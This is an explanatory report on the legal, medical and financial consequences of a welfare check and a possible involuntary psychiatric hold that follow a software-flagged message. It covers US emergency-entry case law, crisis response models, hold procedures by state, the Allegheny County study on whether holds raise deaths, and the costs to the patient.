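### When police may enter a home

If Maya opens the door, officers can talk to her. If nobody answers, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires them to get a warrant or permission before going in. Emergencies are an exception, and two recent Supreme Court cases about that exception began with welfare checks.

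In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), a Rhode Island woman asked police to check on her husband, Edward Caniglia, because she feared he was suicidal. He agreed to go to a hospital for an evaluation. While he was away, officers entered the home and took his guns without a warrant. Lower courts approved this as "community caretaking", an idea the Supreme Court had earlier applied to police work such as dealing with disabled cars. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning for homes but kept the narrower exception for emergency aid, as Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS applies emergency aid exception to warrant requirement without further gloss* (2026) explains.

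Police can still make welfare checks after *Caniglia*. In a separate opinion in the case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that police could certainly enter a woman's home if she had told a hotline she was contemplating suicide and then didn't answer the door.

The second case, *Case v. Montana*, was about how sure officers have to be that someone needs emergency help before they enter a home without a warrant. William Case's former girlfriend told police that he had threatened suicide during a phone call and that the line had gone silent. Officers knocked, got no answer and went in about 40 minutes later. When Case emerged from a closet, an officer thought he saw a gun and shot him. Case survived, and prosecutors charged him with assaulting an officer. He asked the courts to throw out the evidence because police had no warrant.

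The Supreme Court ruled against Case 9–0 on January 14, 2026. It held that police can enter a home without a warrant when they have an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside needs urgent help, according to SCOTUSblog's *Case v. Montana*. The Court refused Case's request to require probable cause, the standard for criminal searches. But it also criticized Montana's highest court for using a test that resembled "reasonable suspicion", the lower standard for briefly stopping someone on the street.

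Officers don't need "ironclad proof" of a serious injury to enter without a warrant, according to an earlier Supreme Court case quoted in Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds Warrantless Entry in Emergency Aid Case*. Once inside, they may search only as much as they need to help the person and stay safe, according to Associated Press' *Supreme Court sides with Montana police on warrant requirements during emergencies* (2026).

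Neither case involved a software flag. In *Case*, the officers had a detailed account from someone who had just spoken with him by phone. If Maya had slept through the knocking, the officers would have had her sister's description of a notification that didn't quote Maya or mention a plan. That evidence seems much weaker, though a court might give some weight to Maya not answering the phone or the door.

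### When police may take someone to a hospital

A lawful entry doesn't by itself allow officers to take anyone away. State law determines when they can, and it usually requires that the person seem mentally ill and dangerous to themselves or others. Federal courts generally require probable cause to believe this. In principle, a vague report might justify going in to look for someone, but officers would need more evidence before taking that person to a hospital.

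The visit itself, though, can produce what looks like evidence of a crisis. Maya is crying because police have just woken her in her bedroom at one in the morning. An officer who has never met her can't easily tell whether she is reacting to the visit or is in a psychiatric crisis.

Consent can also be less voluntary than it looks. The woman in Ohio whom Facebook reported had to choose between going to the hospital voluntarily and going in police custody. The 988 Lifeline counts a dispatch as voluntary only if the person agreed without coercion, but this standard applies to the decision to send help, not to what officers say when they arrive.

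### Deaths, injuries and handcuffs

William Case survived, so he isn't in the Washington Post's database, the best-known count of police shootings. It covers 2015 to 2024 and includes only people whom on-duty officers shot and killed. About one in five had shown signs of mental illness. The newspaper also identified 178 cases from 2019 to 2021, or about 60 a year, in which police killed someone they had been called to help. Both figures leave out people who survived a shooting and people who died after officers restrained them or used a stun gun.

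*Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* cites a similar figure from December 2022, that mental illness or a substance use disorder was present in 21% of deaths involving police. It compares this with the at most 5% of the population who have a serious and persistent mental illness. This exaggerates the difference because the 21% covers a much broader set of conditions. Many of the deaths also happened during crimes or traffic stops rather than welfare checks.

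We can't calculate the risk of a single welfare check from these numbers because there is no national count of checks. The risk of death is probably very small, since police make a great many of these visits, but it is likely higher if the person has a weapon or officers expect one.

Lesser harms are harder to count. The FBI collects data on police use of force only when it results in death or serious injury, or when an officer fires at someone, so handcuffing alone isn't counted. Police agencies also take part voluntarily. Many departments handcuff anyone they transport, including people on their way to a psychiatric evaluation who aren't suspected of a crime. I know of no national figure for how often this happens. Maya's neighbors could see police lead her out in handcuffs because of a message about her last day at work.

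988 requires counselors to be trained on these dangers, including the risk of injury or death, the trauma and shame, and the chance that someone won't seek help again. The training must also cover discrimination against people of color, LGBTQ+ people and people with disabilities.

*Behavioral Crisis and First Response* draws on interviews with 25 people from Chicago shelters and community organizations, who called 911 two or three times a month on average. Some described officers who escalated a situation or used coercion, while others described responders who refused to help. The interviewees valued officers with special crisis training but still wanted armed police to have a smaller role.

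### Mobile crisis teams

A mobile crisis team usually consists of mental health workers who travel to the person, often without police. 988 centers must set up a formal relationship with any such team in their area, or document that they tried.

In the median state, these teams resolved 67% of their visits without more intensive services, according to NRI. This is encouraging, but the teams probably get calmer cases than police do, so they might not do as well on the visits police make. The figure also doesn't measure how people were doing a month later.

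The evidence from Denver is better, but it is about crime. When the city began sending a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some 911 calls, reports of minor crimes fell by 34% in the areas covered, according to a 2022 study by Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne. They found no sign that violent crime rose. They didn't test whether the teams prevent suicide.

The main limitation of mobile teams is availability. In Gould and colleagues' 2012 sample, they were involved in only about 5% of high-risk calls. There are more teams now, but KFF warns that pressure on state budgets may make community crisis services harder to sustain. A two-hour wait for a team is acceptable in Maya's case, but too long when someone has already attempted suicide.

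### Clinicians who work with police

In a co-response program, a clinician goes with an officer. This keeps some of the speed and protection of a police response and adds someone trained to judge whether the person needs a hospital.

The best evidence I know of is from San Mateo County, California, where four cities began pairing police with clinicians. In a 2025 study, Dee and Pyne compared these cities with others in the county and found that the program reduced involuntary psychiatric detentions by about one-sixth. That suggests police working alone had been detaining some people whom a clinician would not have detained. But fewer detentions are an improvement only if those people stayed safe, and the estimate comes from a single county.

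Rural departments often can't afford to send a clinician, so some use video. In the program described in *Virtual Partnership Addressing Mental Health Crises*, officers gave the person a tablet and some privacy to talk to a clinician for 15 to 60 minutes. More than half of the requests involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The clinician then made a recommendation, which the officers nearly always followed. This shows that officers will accept a second opinion before they decide, though it doesn't show that the recommendations were right.

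A video call with a clinician would suit many flagged messages. The clinician could ask Maya about Friday while the officers waited in the hall, and could learn that she was leaving her job without anyone having to take her anywhere.

### Right Care, Right Person in England

England has tried to reduce the number of police visits rather than change who goes on them. Humberside Police developed the Right Care, Right Person policy in 2020, and in July 2023 police and health leaders signed a national agreement to adopt it. Under this policy, police respond to a welfare concern if they need to investigate a crime or if someone faces a real and immediate risk of death or serious harm. Otherwise, the police control room directs the caller to a health or social care service.

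This sets a higher threshold for sending police. A call like the one from Maya's sister might not meet it, since she couldn't say that Maya had a plan or was in immediate danger. A control room could reasonably tell her to keep trying Maya's phone, ask a neighbor to knock, or call a mental health crisis line.

Humberside reported saving more than 1,000 officer hours a month, but that figure doesn't show whether the visits police stopped making were unnecessary. The person may be better off if a health worker goes instead, but if nobody goes, the policy has replaced some false positives with false negatives. Mental health charities warned that this could happen where services were already short of staff. To find out what happened, each force would need to check who, if anyone, reached the people in the calls it turned down, and whether those people survived.

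## Deciding on a hold, and whether holds prevent deaths

Two police officers have decided that Maya should be in the emergency department, but the physician there can still send her home. Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, the physician can ask her what happens on Friday, but then has to decide whether to believe her answer.

### How a hold works in Pennsylvania

Section 302 of Pennsylvania's Mental Health Procedures Act allows an emergency hold for someone who may be suicidal only if, within the past 30 days, the person attempted suicide, or threatened it and took a step to carry out the threat. Maya's message is at most a threat, so it doesn't meet this standard by itself. But the physician has to judge what counts as a step toward suicide. If Maya has been saying goodbye to people all week, that could look like one, even though the people were her colleagues.

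Maya's case has followed the usual steps so far: a referral, a ride with the police and an examination by an emergency physician. Emanuel and colleagues describe the timing. A government delegate's approval of a relative's request lasts 30 days, but the evaluation usually follows within hours. A physician must examine the person within two hours of arrival. Otherwise the hospital is supposed to let them go, though this seems to be very rare. If the physician orders a hold, other doctors take over on a psychiatric ward. If they ask a court to extend the hold beyond the first five days, the hearing usually takes place about three days after the emergency physician's decision.

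Even before anyone reaches a hospital, the outcome depends partly on which delegate happens to take the call. Among the 27 delegates who had each handled at least 100 calls, some approved 73% and others 95%.

The researchers studied 16,630 first-time evaluations in Allegheny County between June 2014 and the end of 2023, and 12,909 of them (78%) ended in hospitalization. Ward doctors asked to extend about half of these holds, and magistrates approved 73% of the requests, so 63% of the people held could not be kept beyond the first five days. When nobody requested an extension, presumably no court ever considered whether the emergency physician had been right.

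### Other states and England

US laws typically allow a hold when people are a danger to themselves or others, or can't care for themselves, according to *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization*. The procedures vary much more than the grounds. Pim Welle, one of the Allegheny researchers, described several to Aftab in *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*. The table also includes California and England.

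| Place | Who can start the hold | First time limit | What a longer stay requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | An emergency physician, after a referral | 5 days | A court hearing |
| North Carolina | Two physicians, who must agree within 24 hours | 10 days | A judge's review |
| Florida | A police officer, clinician or court | 72 hours | A court petition |
| California | A police officer or authorized clinician | 72 hours | The hospital's certification for up to 14 more days, with a hearing within four days |
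| England (for assessment) | Two doctors and an approved mental health professional | 28 days | A new application, for treatment lasting up to six months |

A shorter time limit doesn't necessarily protect people better from mistakes. In Florida and California, an officer can start a 72-hour hold on their own judgment, although the hospital can release the person sooner. North Carolina allows a hold twice as long as Pennsylvania's, but gives a second physician a chance to catch the first one's error.

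The legal tests differ too. Florida's Baker Act allows holds for people whose recent behavior shows they are likely to cause serious bodily harm soon, and for people whose self-neglect threatens them with substantial harm. In both cases, the person must also have refused an examination or be unable to decide about one. California allows holds for danger to oneself or others and for "grave disability", which since January 2026 has included some people with severe addiction in every county. Neither state has Pennsylvania's explicit rule that a suicide threat must come with an act, so a message could do more to justify a hold in Florida or California.

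In England, the Mental Health Act allows detention to protect a person's own health, even when no one's life is at risk. But police can't use their main emergency power under the act inside a private home, so the officers in Maya's bedroom could not use it to take her away without a warrant.

*The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) describes how US states spent decades narrowing their commitment laws to protect liberty and are now broadening them. Broader criteria bring more doubtful cases to emergency departments, so the effect of a hold on people in these cases matters a great deal.

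### Why a doctor may hold someone over a forwarded message

Maya tells the physician that Friday is her last day at work. This is true, but a suicidal person might also say it to be allowed to go home. The physician knows about the notification only from the officers, who heard about it from Maya's sister, and has perhaps 20 minutes with Maya, who is frightened, at two in the morning. A call to the sister could settle it if she knows about the job, but if she doesn't answer, the physician has to guess.

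Guessing is common even with better information. One doctor told Welle that he "rarely" finished one of these exams feeling certain about his decision.

Fear of liability pushes clinicians toward a hold. Aftab writes in *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* (Psychiatry at the Margins) that a physician faces no penalty if a hold causes someone to lose a job or leaves them at greater risk three months later, and that clinicians learn to admit patients when in doubt.

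Families add pressure too. Hospital administrators told Emanuel and colleagues about exhausted caregivers who had run out of other options, and about people who feared for their own safety. In March 2012, a mentally ill man shot two people dead and injured seven others at a psychiatric hospital in Pittsburgh. Medical staff had been considering whether to have him evaluated again. Physicians who remember that shooting may also be reluctant to send patients home.

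Physicians differ in how often they hospitalize the people they evaluate. In the Allegheny sample, 46 of the 424 physicians hospitalized everyone, while one hospitalized 11%. Such extremes are partly chance, because some physicians had seen as few as 15 patients, and a physician with an average rate would have about a 1 in 40 chance of holding all 15. The range from the 5th percentile (64%) to the 95th (93%) is a better measure of how much physicians differ. Psychiatrists and physicians with less than ten years' experience tended to hold people less often.

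If Maya is a doubtful case, whether she goes home may depend on who happens to be free.

### What the Allegheny County study measured

That same luck allowed Emanuel and colleagues to study the effects of holds. In a simple comparison, people whom doctors held and people whom they released did not differ significantly in deaths or violent-crime charges. But doctors tend to hold the people who look worse, so the holds may have lowered their risk to that of the people released.

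The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that changes whether people get a treatment but has no other connection with how they fare. They used the strictness of the physician who happened to take the case.

For example, imagine that a lenient and a strict physician each see 1,000 similar patients. The lenient one holds 640 and the strict one 930. Within three months, four of the lenient physician's patients and seven of the strict physician's have died by suicide or overdose. The strict physician therefore had 290 more holds and three more deaths, or about one extra death per 100 extra holds.

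The real analysis does this with all 424 physicians. It compares only patients who came to the same hospital at a similar time of day and in the same month, and it measures each physician's strictness from their *other* patients. The researchers began with 45,100 evaluations and kept only first evaluations of adults under 65, because hospitals sometimes send returning patients, children and elderly people to particular doctors, which would distort the comparison.

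The answer applies only to judgment-call cases, the 43% or so whom some physicians would hold and others would release. For them, the study estimated that a hold had these effects within three months:

| Outcome | If released | If held | Difference | Approximate 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 point | 0.2 to 1.8 points |
| Violent-crime charge | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.6 points | 0.4 to 4.8 points |

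The ranges implied by the paper's standard errors are wide, so a hold might raise the risk of death only slightly or by a lot. The paper's phrase "nearly doubles" also depends on the 1.1% baseline, which is itself an estimate. Among all the people doctors released, only about 0.4% died by suicide or overdose within three months.

Some sentences in the paper give effects that are about ten times too large, and Psychiatry at the Margins repeats them. According to these sentences, when a physician's tendency to hospitalize rises by 10 percentage points, a patient's risk of death rises by 0.98 points, but the paper's results table implies about 0.08 points. The mistake doesn't affect the estimates for a hold itself.

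An emergency physician may never hear of the one extra death per 100 holds, because it usually happens after another doctor has discharged the patient.

### Why a hold might raise the risk of death

The study found little support for one possible reason, lost drug tolerance. Someone who stops using opioids for a week in hospital may die from a dose that they used to survive. Lost tolerance should cause a burst of deaths soon after people leave hospital, but the gap in deaths between held and released patients grew over several months. Deaths also rose significantly among people with no diagnosed substance use disorder, though some of them may have had an undiagnosed one.

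Another possibility is that held patients got less care afterward, but the researchers found no significant change in outpatient visits or filled prescriptions for antipsychotic drugs. There could still have been a small benefit or a small harm, but the result is disappointing for an intervention that is supposed to connect people with treatment. The clearest changes were lost earnings and, for some people, a stay in a homeless shelter.

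Emanuel and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Joshua Jordan and Dale McNiel, *Perceived Coercion During Admission Into Psychiatric Hospitalization Increases Risk of Suicide Attempts After Discharge*, which found that patients who felt coerced during admission were more likely to attempt suicide after discharge. The coercion itself may do harm, perhaps by making people avoid help. But more desperate people may also resist admission more, and so feel more coerced.

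### Which objections survive

The writer Freddie deBoer, the study's best-known critic, wants it retracted and criticizes it in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. He credits a psychiatric hospitalization with saving his life. Some of his objections rest on a misreading, but others are sound.

DeBoer points out that serious mental illness was much more common among the people doctors held than among those they released. The paper's table shows 45% and 29%, respectively, among patients whose diagnoses the county could see. He compares blaming the holds for worse outcomes to giving antibiotics only to people with severe infections and then blaming the drug when they recover more slowly.

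That is a good objection to the simple comparison but not to the main result, which compares everyone who saw stricter physicians with everyone who saw more lenient ones, whether or not they were held. DeBoer also mistakenly thinks that judgment-call cases are patients whom two doctors examined and disagreed about. One physician decided each case, and the researchers inferred the size of the judgment-call group from how much physicians' hold rates differed.

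The comparison fails if strict physicians are assigned sicker patients. DeBoer suggests this could happen through work schedules, or informally, when a doctor avoids certain patients or a nurse has a grudge.

Comparing patients within the same hospital and shift largely accounts for differences in physicians' schedules. To check for informal sorting, the researchers tested whether patients' traits, including age, sex, earlier emergency visits and the reason for the referral, predicted how strict their physician was. Together, the traits strongly predicted who would be held, but not the physician's strictness. One trait, an earlier violent-crime charge, was slightly linked to strictness. The researchers attribute this to chance, which is plausible when a study tests so many traits, but the link is a concern because violent-crime charges are also one of the study's outcomes.

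DeBoer replies that such records leave out what matters most, such as how severe someone's symptoms were that night. He's right that nobody can check this. But it would explain the result only if strict doctors got patients who were sicker in ways that didn't show up in their history or the reason for their referral, which seems unlikely.

A strict physician might also give different advice or write different notes, and either could affect what happens to patients. The researchers answer that emergency physicians don't treat people on the ward or decide whether to extend holds. Among held patients, those with stricter physicians were no more likely to have a hearing or a longer stay.

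This answer covers only the patients who stayed. A lenient physician may send many people home because they are good at calming patients, making safety plans and arranging follow-up. If so, part of the apparent harm from holds would instead reflect the better care that lenient physicians give. The researchers acknowledge that no test can fully exclude this possibility. Even so, patients in the study did worse with stricter physicians, which is a reason to learn what the lenient ones do differently.

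The method assumes that a strict physician would generally hold anyone a lenient one would. Statisticians call this *monotonicity*. DeBoer doubts it, because one doctor may worry most about suicidal thoughts and another about aggression.

The researchers tested whether physicians who were strict with one group of patients were also strict with others. They were, but the correlations were only about 0.2 to 0.4. Welle told Aftab that physicians' tendencies were "fairly constant", which overstates their consistency, although correlations based on a few dozen patients per doctor will always look weak. A better defense comes from measuring strictness separately for people who had reportedly attempted suicide and for everyone else, which gave an estimated rise in deaths of 1.5 points. A similar split by danger to others gave 1.6. The assumption that physicians are consistently strict or lenient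 isn't perfectly true, but the effect remains when it is relaxed.

The result rests on fewer than 100 deaths if people in both groups died at about the same rate, as the simple comparison suggests. Welle argues that a sample that was too small would not have produced a statistically significant result. This only partly addresses the problem, because small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

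The estimate for deaths also changes with the method:

| Analysis | Extra deaths per 100 holds | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Main result, after 3 months | 1.0 | Yes |
| After 6 months | 1.5 | Yes |
| After 12 months | 2.4 | Yes |
| Including deaths after a violent-crime charge | 0.7 | No |
| Strictness adjusted for all recorded patient traits | 0.6 | No |
| Each physician treated as a separate instrument | 0.5 | No |
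| Strictness measured from one half of the shifts and applied to the other | 1.5 | Yes |

The main analysis apparently leaves out deaths that followed a violent-crime charge, partly to avoid counting the same person under both outcomes. The fourth row includes those deaths, and the result is no longer statistically significant. That row deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because a test of whether holds save lives should count every death.

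All the estimates point in the same direction, and none suggests that holds prevented deaths in this group. This is fairly good evidence that holding people in doubtful cases does not save lives. The evidence that it causes deaths is weaker, and the evidence for the exact figure of one death per 100 holds is weaker still.

DeBoer rightly complains that the study doesn't measure whether people got better, or whether they survived a suicide attempt after a doctor sent them home. A hold could reduce nonfatal attempts and still raise deaths, though that would be strange. The study also combines suicides with overdoses, many of which are accidents, so it doesn't show that suicides alone increased.

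Allegheny County may not be typical. Its rate of holds is fairly close to the national estimate (307 per 100,000 people compared with 357), but its doctors hold 78% of the people they evaluate for the first time. Where doctors hold only half, the people they are unsure about are probably sicker, and a hold might help them. Welle wants to repeat the study elsewhere, but no replication appears to have come out in 2026.

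### Clear cases and people flagged by software

The study provides no evidence about the remaining 57% of people, for whom nearly all physicians would make the same decision. If someone has just attempted suicide and says they will try again, almost every physician would hold them, so there is no similar group of released patients to compare them with. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy conclude that the county overuses holds in judgment-call cases, but they warn against concluding that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good.

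Aftab concludes from the study that physicians should discharge a patient if some reasonable clinicians would. The rule is sensible, but a physician working alone at night can't easily know what colleagues would do. Asking a second physician, as North Carolina requires, would help. If the two disagreed about Maya, that would be a strong sign that she should go home.

People flagged by software may differ from the people in this study. About two-thirds of the judgment-call patients were men, a third had a previous criminal charge, and half had a previous emergency visit. In 59% of their cases, the person who made the referral reported a suicide attempt. Maya has written one ambiguous message and has no such history.

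It's unclear which way this changes the result. Someone in little danger has less to gain from a hold, and someone with a steady job may have more to lose. The study contains a hint that deaths rose most among the patients doctors were least inclined to hold, but that pattern wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers give it little weight. The sample excluded everyone under 18, so it can't show whether the hospitalizations of students in Polk County helped or harmed them.

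The evaluation may also harm a flagged person, even if the physician sends them home. The researchers tested this by comparing people whose calls went to stricter delegates with people whose calls went to more lenient ones. They found no significant effect on deaths, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large harm or a large benefit.

### What other studies found

Other research covers more patients, but it is harder to separate the effect of hospitalization from the reasons people were admitted. Most of this research also covers psychiatric admissions in general, including voluntary ones.

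*Suicide Risk Among Hospitalized Versus Discharged Deliberate Self-Harm Patients* (Goldman-Mellor, Bhat and colleagues, 2022) followed 57,312 people who came to California emergency departments after harming themselves. Within a year, 400 of them had died by suicide, or seven per 1,000, compared with 0.1 per 1,000 in the state's general population. Hospitals had admitted about two-thirds of the patients, and the suicide rate was about twice as high among those admitted as among those who went home.

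When the researchers compared patients with similar records, the difference was no longer significant for women or for people aged 30 to 49. Admitted men still had 5.4 more suicides per 1,000 than discharged men with similar records, and the gaps for patients under 30 and over 50 were similar or smaller.

Goldman-Mellor and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain the gaps only if it at least tripled the risk of suicide and was at least three times as common among admitted patients, which they consider a demanding condition. A patient telling the doctor "I still want to die" might well meet it, and hospital billing records wouldn't include that statement. The data also don't show who entered the hospital involuntarily. The study is a reason to doubt that admission prevents many suicides, but it doesn't show that admission causes them.

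The most useful study for deciding whom to admit is *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors* (Ross, Bossarte and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 196,610 emergency department and urgent care visits by US veterans with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, 11.9% of those who were hospitalized attempted suicide in the next 12 months, compared with 12.0% of those who weren't.

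That near-tie hides large differences:

- For veterans who had attempted suicide within the past day, hospitalization was associated with about 7 to 10 fewer people per 100 making another attempt.
- For most veterans whose last attempt was two to seven days earlier, it made no clear difference.
- The same was true of most veterans who had suicidal thoughts but no recent attempt.

Overall, hospitalization was associated with a lower risk for 28% of patients and a higher risk for 24%. The researchers estimated that a rule based on these patterns could reduce suicide attempts by 16% and hospitalizations by 13%. The rule is preliminary, and the patients were mostly middle-aged men. But the finding matters for flagged messages, which usually reveal suicidal thoughts rather than an attempt in the past day. If the same pattern holds for other people, a flag that reveals only suicidal thoughts is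 a poor reason to hospitalize someone, even when the software and everyone who later read the message interpreted it correctly.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Allegheny study, where many judgment-call patients had reportedly attempted suicide. Pennsylvania's criteria cover the past 30 days and include threats accompanied by some action, so many of those attempts were probably not from the past day. Physicians would also be more likely to agree about someone who had attempted suicide that morning, so that person would be a clear case.

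Some evidence also favors admission. In *Psychiatric Hospital Admission and Later Mental Health, Crime, and Labor Market Outcomes*, Fallesen and Landersø used another source of chance variation, how full Danish psychiatric hospitals had been in the weeks before a patient's first contact. When beds are scarce, a hospital may send home someone it would otherwise have admitted. They found that admission substantially reduced crime and self-harm in the short run but led to more readmissions and less work in the long run.

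The Danish result on crime is nearly the opposite of the Allegheny result. The studies involve different health systems and patients, and the Danish one covers psychiatric admission generally, so both could be right. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that admission helps people who would have accepted it and harms people whom police bring in by force.

### The weeks after discharge

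The risk of suicide often continues after the hospital stay. Among male veterans discharged from psychiatric wards, it was highest in the first 90 days and stayed elevated for the rest of the year, according to *Shorter- and Longer-Term Risk for Suicide Among Male US Military Veterans* (2021). Karolinska Institutet's *High risk of suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (2025) reports that the risk is also particularly high after discharge in Sweden, where more than 10,000 people a year receive involuntary inpatient care.

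These figures show how little a short hold can achieve by itself. Keeping someone safe for five days may prevent an impulsive act, but most of the dangerous period comes after they go home. The figures don't show that the hospital stay caused the deaths, since people usually enter a psychiatric ward at one of the worst moments of their lives.

Choosing whom to follow up is also harder than ranking people by risk. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* points out that the patients at highest risk aren't necessarily those whom treatment helps most. Even when a model correctly identifies someone as high-risk, a doctor still has to decide whether to admit them, arrange a visit the next morning or phone them every week.

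Aftab lists several alternatives to a locked ward or going home, including crisis houses, short-stay stabilization units and respite centers run by people who have been through a crisis themselves. He describes all of these as badly underfunded. If one is available, a physician who is unsure about Maya could offer her a bed for the night and a proper conversation in the morning. Otherwise, the physician has to choose between keeping her on a ward for up to five days and giving her a referral she may never use.

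## Medical bills, lost work and other costs to the person held

Suppose the physician decides early on Thursday morning to hold Maya. The hospital can keep her until Tuesday. She will miss her last day at the old job and, if she was due to start a new one on Monday, her first day there. She will probably get a bill in a few weeks.

### Why patients get bills for care they refused

US hospitals usually charge for a forced admission as they would for any other. Morris and Kleinman's *Involuntary Commitments* (2020), one of the few papers on the subject, notes that Congress's 1980 list of rights for mental health patients covered visitors and telephone access but not who pays for care.

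The legal theory behind these bills is an implied contract. Courts can require an accident victim to pay for surgery performed while they were unconscious, even though they never agreed to it, because the care was necessary. A psychiatric hold differs because the person was awake and may have refused care.

In 2000 Iowa's Supreme Court applied the theory anyway. A hospital sought nearly $3,000 from a man it had held after he allegedly threatened to harm himself. He had signed a form accepting the charges, but he said a nurse had woken him at about 5 a.m. and told him he might not get his belongings back if he didn't sign. The court ruled that he had to pay because the stay was "of medical benefit to him".

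That reasoning seems to leave room for a challenge by someone held by mistake, since a person who was never in danger got little benefit from the hold. But they would have to prove they were never in danger, and the hospital can always argue that they are alive because of the hold.

A New Jersey hospital cut a patient's bill for forced care from more than $65,000 to about $6,700 because he was uninsured, then sued him when he didn't finish his charity care paperwork on time. The hospital won at first, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2018 because the hospital had followed the wrong charity care procedure, not because the court objected to charging for forced care.

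Few disputes over bills for forced psychiatric care reach a judge. In Michigan Public's *The cost of forced psychiatric care like Britney Spears got* (2021), Ira Burnim, legal director of the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law, said he had seen only a handful of rulings. Patients rarely hire a lawyer, but when they do, debt collectors often drop the case.

Some states make the government pay part of the cost. A Wyoming statute published by FindLaw requires the county to pay for the first 72 hours of detention, treatment and transport, not counting weekends and holidays, with some exceptions. Oregon can refuse to pay a hospital for emergency psychiatric care if the patient did not meet the criteria for admission, according to Public.Law's *ORS 426.241*. That gives hospitals a reason to avoid mistaken holds, unless they can bill the patient instead.

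Relatives may also have to pay. Appel (2023) writes that several states have made involuntary addiction treatment depend on the family's ability and willingness to pay.

### What insurance covers

Morris and Kleinman cite figures for about 2 million hospital stays in 2016 by patients under 65 whose main diagnosis was a mental or substance use disorder. The figures cover both voluntary and involuntary stays. Public programs such as Medicaid were the main expected payer for about 60% of the stays and private insurers for 27%. In another 10%, the patient had to pay or the hospital charged nothing.

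Insured patients can still owe a lot. Most private plans have a deductible, which the patient pays before the insurer pays anything, and coinsurance, which is the patient's share of the rest.

The No Surprises Act, a federal law that took effect in 2022, bars hospitals with out-of-network emergency departments from charging privately insured patients more for emergency care than an in-network hospital could. This protection continues after the patient is stable, unless the patient is able to travel and freely agrees to give it up, which someone on a hold can hardly do. It is less certain after a transfer to a separate psychiatric hospital.

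The law doesn't reduce deductibles, and it doesn't apply to ground ambulances. An ambulance company can therefore bill the patient for whatever the insurer doesn't pay, unless state law forbids it.

Medicaid patients usually owe little or nothing, but they can still be billed for an ambulance. ABC Action News' *Single mom fights ambulance bill for adopted mentally disabled son* describes a Florida mother who was billed after a hospital sent her five-year-old to a psychiatric facility under the Baker Act. Medicaid's rules excluded such rides unless they were in the patient's best interest.

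### An itemized example

A bill for a five-day hold like Maya's might combine these prices:

- **Emergency department.** In *An Observational Study of Telemental Care Delivery*, the average visit cost $5,563 for 38 involuntary patients who had come to rural hospitals because of suicidal thoughts or behavior.
- **Ward.** Emanuel and colleagues put a day on a psychiatric ward at about $670, so five days cost $3,350. Morris and Kleinman cite older data in which hospitals charged about 2.5 times what psychiatric care cost them, which would make the uninsured price $8,375.
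- **Ambulance.** The example assumes $1,000 for a ride from the emergency department to the ward, of which the insurer accepts $600.

The insured patient has a $2,000 deductible and 20% coinsurance.

| Item | Insured patient owes | Uninsured patient owes |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | $2,713 | $5,563 |
| Ambulance | $520 | $1,000 |
| Five days on the ward | $670 | $8,375 |
| Total | $3,903 | $14,938 |

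Even if the physician had sent Maya home that night, she would still owe the first amount, which was for a visit the police forced her to make.

The insured total is probably too low, because private insurers usually pay hospitals more than the Medicaid rate used here for the ward. The uninsured total is more than most people would end up paying. Nonprofit hospitals must have a financial assistance policy, and some states have their own rules, such as California's Hospital Fair Pricing Act. But patients often have to apply for this help, and someone who has just come home from a psychiatric ward may not be able to.

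Rebecca Lewis, an Ohio woman in the Michigan Public story, got a $1,700 bill for a two-day hold. She had called a crisis line herself after she began hearing voices. The person who answered sent her to an evaluation center, where an ambulance was waiting to take her to a hospital. She refused to sign the paperwork accepting the charges and never paid. Three years later, debt collectors were still calling and her credit was damaged.

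Nathaniel Morris, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, told the same outlet that there are no data on how often patients get bills for involuntary care or how much they pay.

### What children's examinations cost

*Costly and Cruel* (2021), a report by the civil rights group Southern Poverty Law Center, counts 37,882 involuntary examinations of children in Florida in 2018–19. It does not give a dollar cost per examination.

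At Allegheny County's prices of $120 for an evaluation and $670 for a day on a ward, the total would be very roughly $30 million a year if every child stayed one day and $80 million if every child stayed three days. The actual total could be higher, because care for children in Florida may cost more than care for adults in Pennsylvania, or lower, because some of the children went home the same day.

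Parents may miss work, lose jobs, and face medical and legal bills, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which doesn't say how common these losses are. One father had to hire a lawyer to get his autistic 10-year-old son released after a night in a psychiatric facility. The boy had become upset over a playground game, and a teacher thought he had said he wanted to hurt himself. Some families have recovered money in court. A group in Palm Beach County won nearly half a million dollars in 2023, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *D.P. et al. v. School Board of Palm Beach County et al.*

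The way facilities earn money can also lengthen a stay. In Florida, a facility can keep someone past the 72-hour limit by petitioning a court for a longer commitment. At one facility in the Tampa area, patients of all ages stayed 8.8 days on average, and the facility dropped 86% of its petitions before a hearing. The center's report presents this practice as a way to increase revenue. Dropping a petition doesn't prove a bad motive, since patients do improve, but the facility can bill for every extra day.

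### How a few days away can cost a job

In the Allegheny County sample, 56% of people had worked at some point in the year before their evaluation. Many employers treat several days of unexplained absence as quitting or grounds for dismissal, and Emanuel and colleagues write that people rarely get a chance to call work before entering the hospital.

The federal Family and Medical Leave Act gives some workers up to 12 weeks of unpaid, job-protected leave for a serious health condition, including one that requires a night in the hospital. A relative can notify the employer if the patient can't. But the worker must have been with the employer for at least a year, so the law wouldn't help Maya if she missed the first day of a new job. The worker must also have worked at least 1,250 hours in the past 12 months, and the employer must have at least 50 employees within 75 miles of the worksite.

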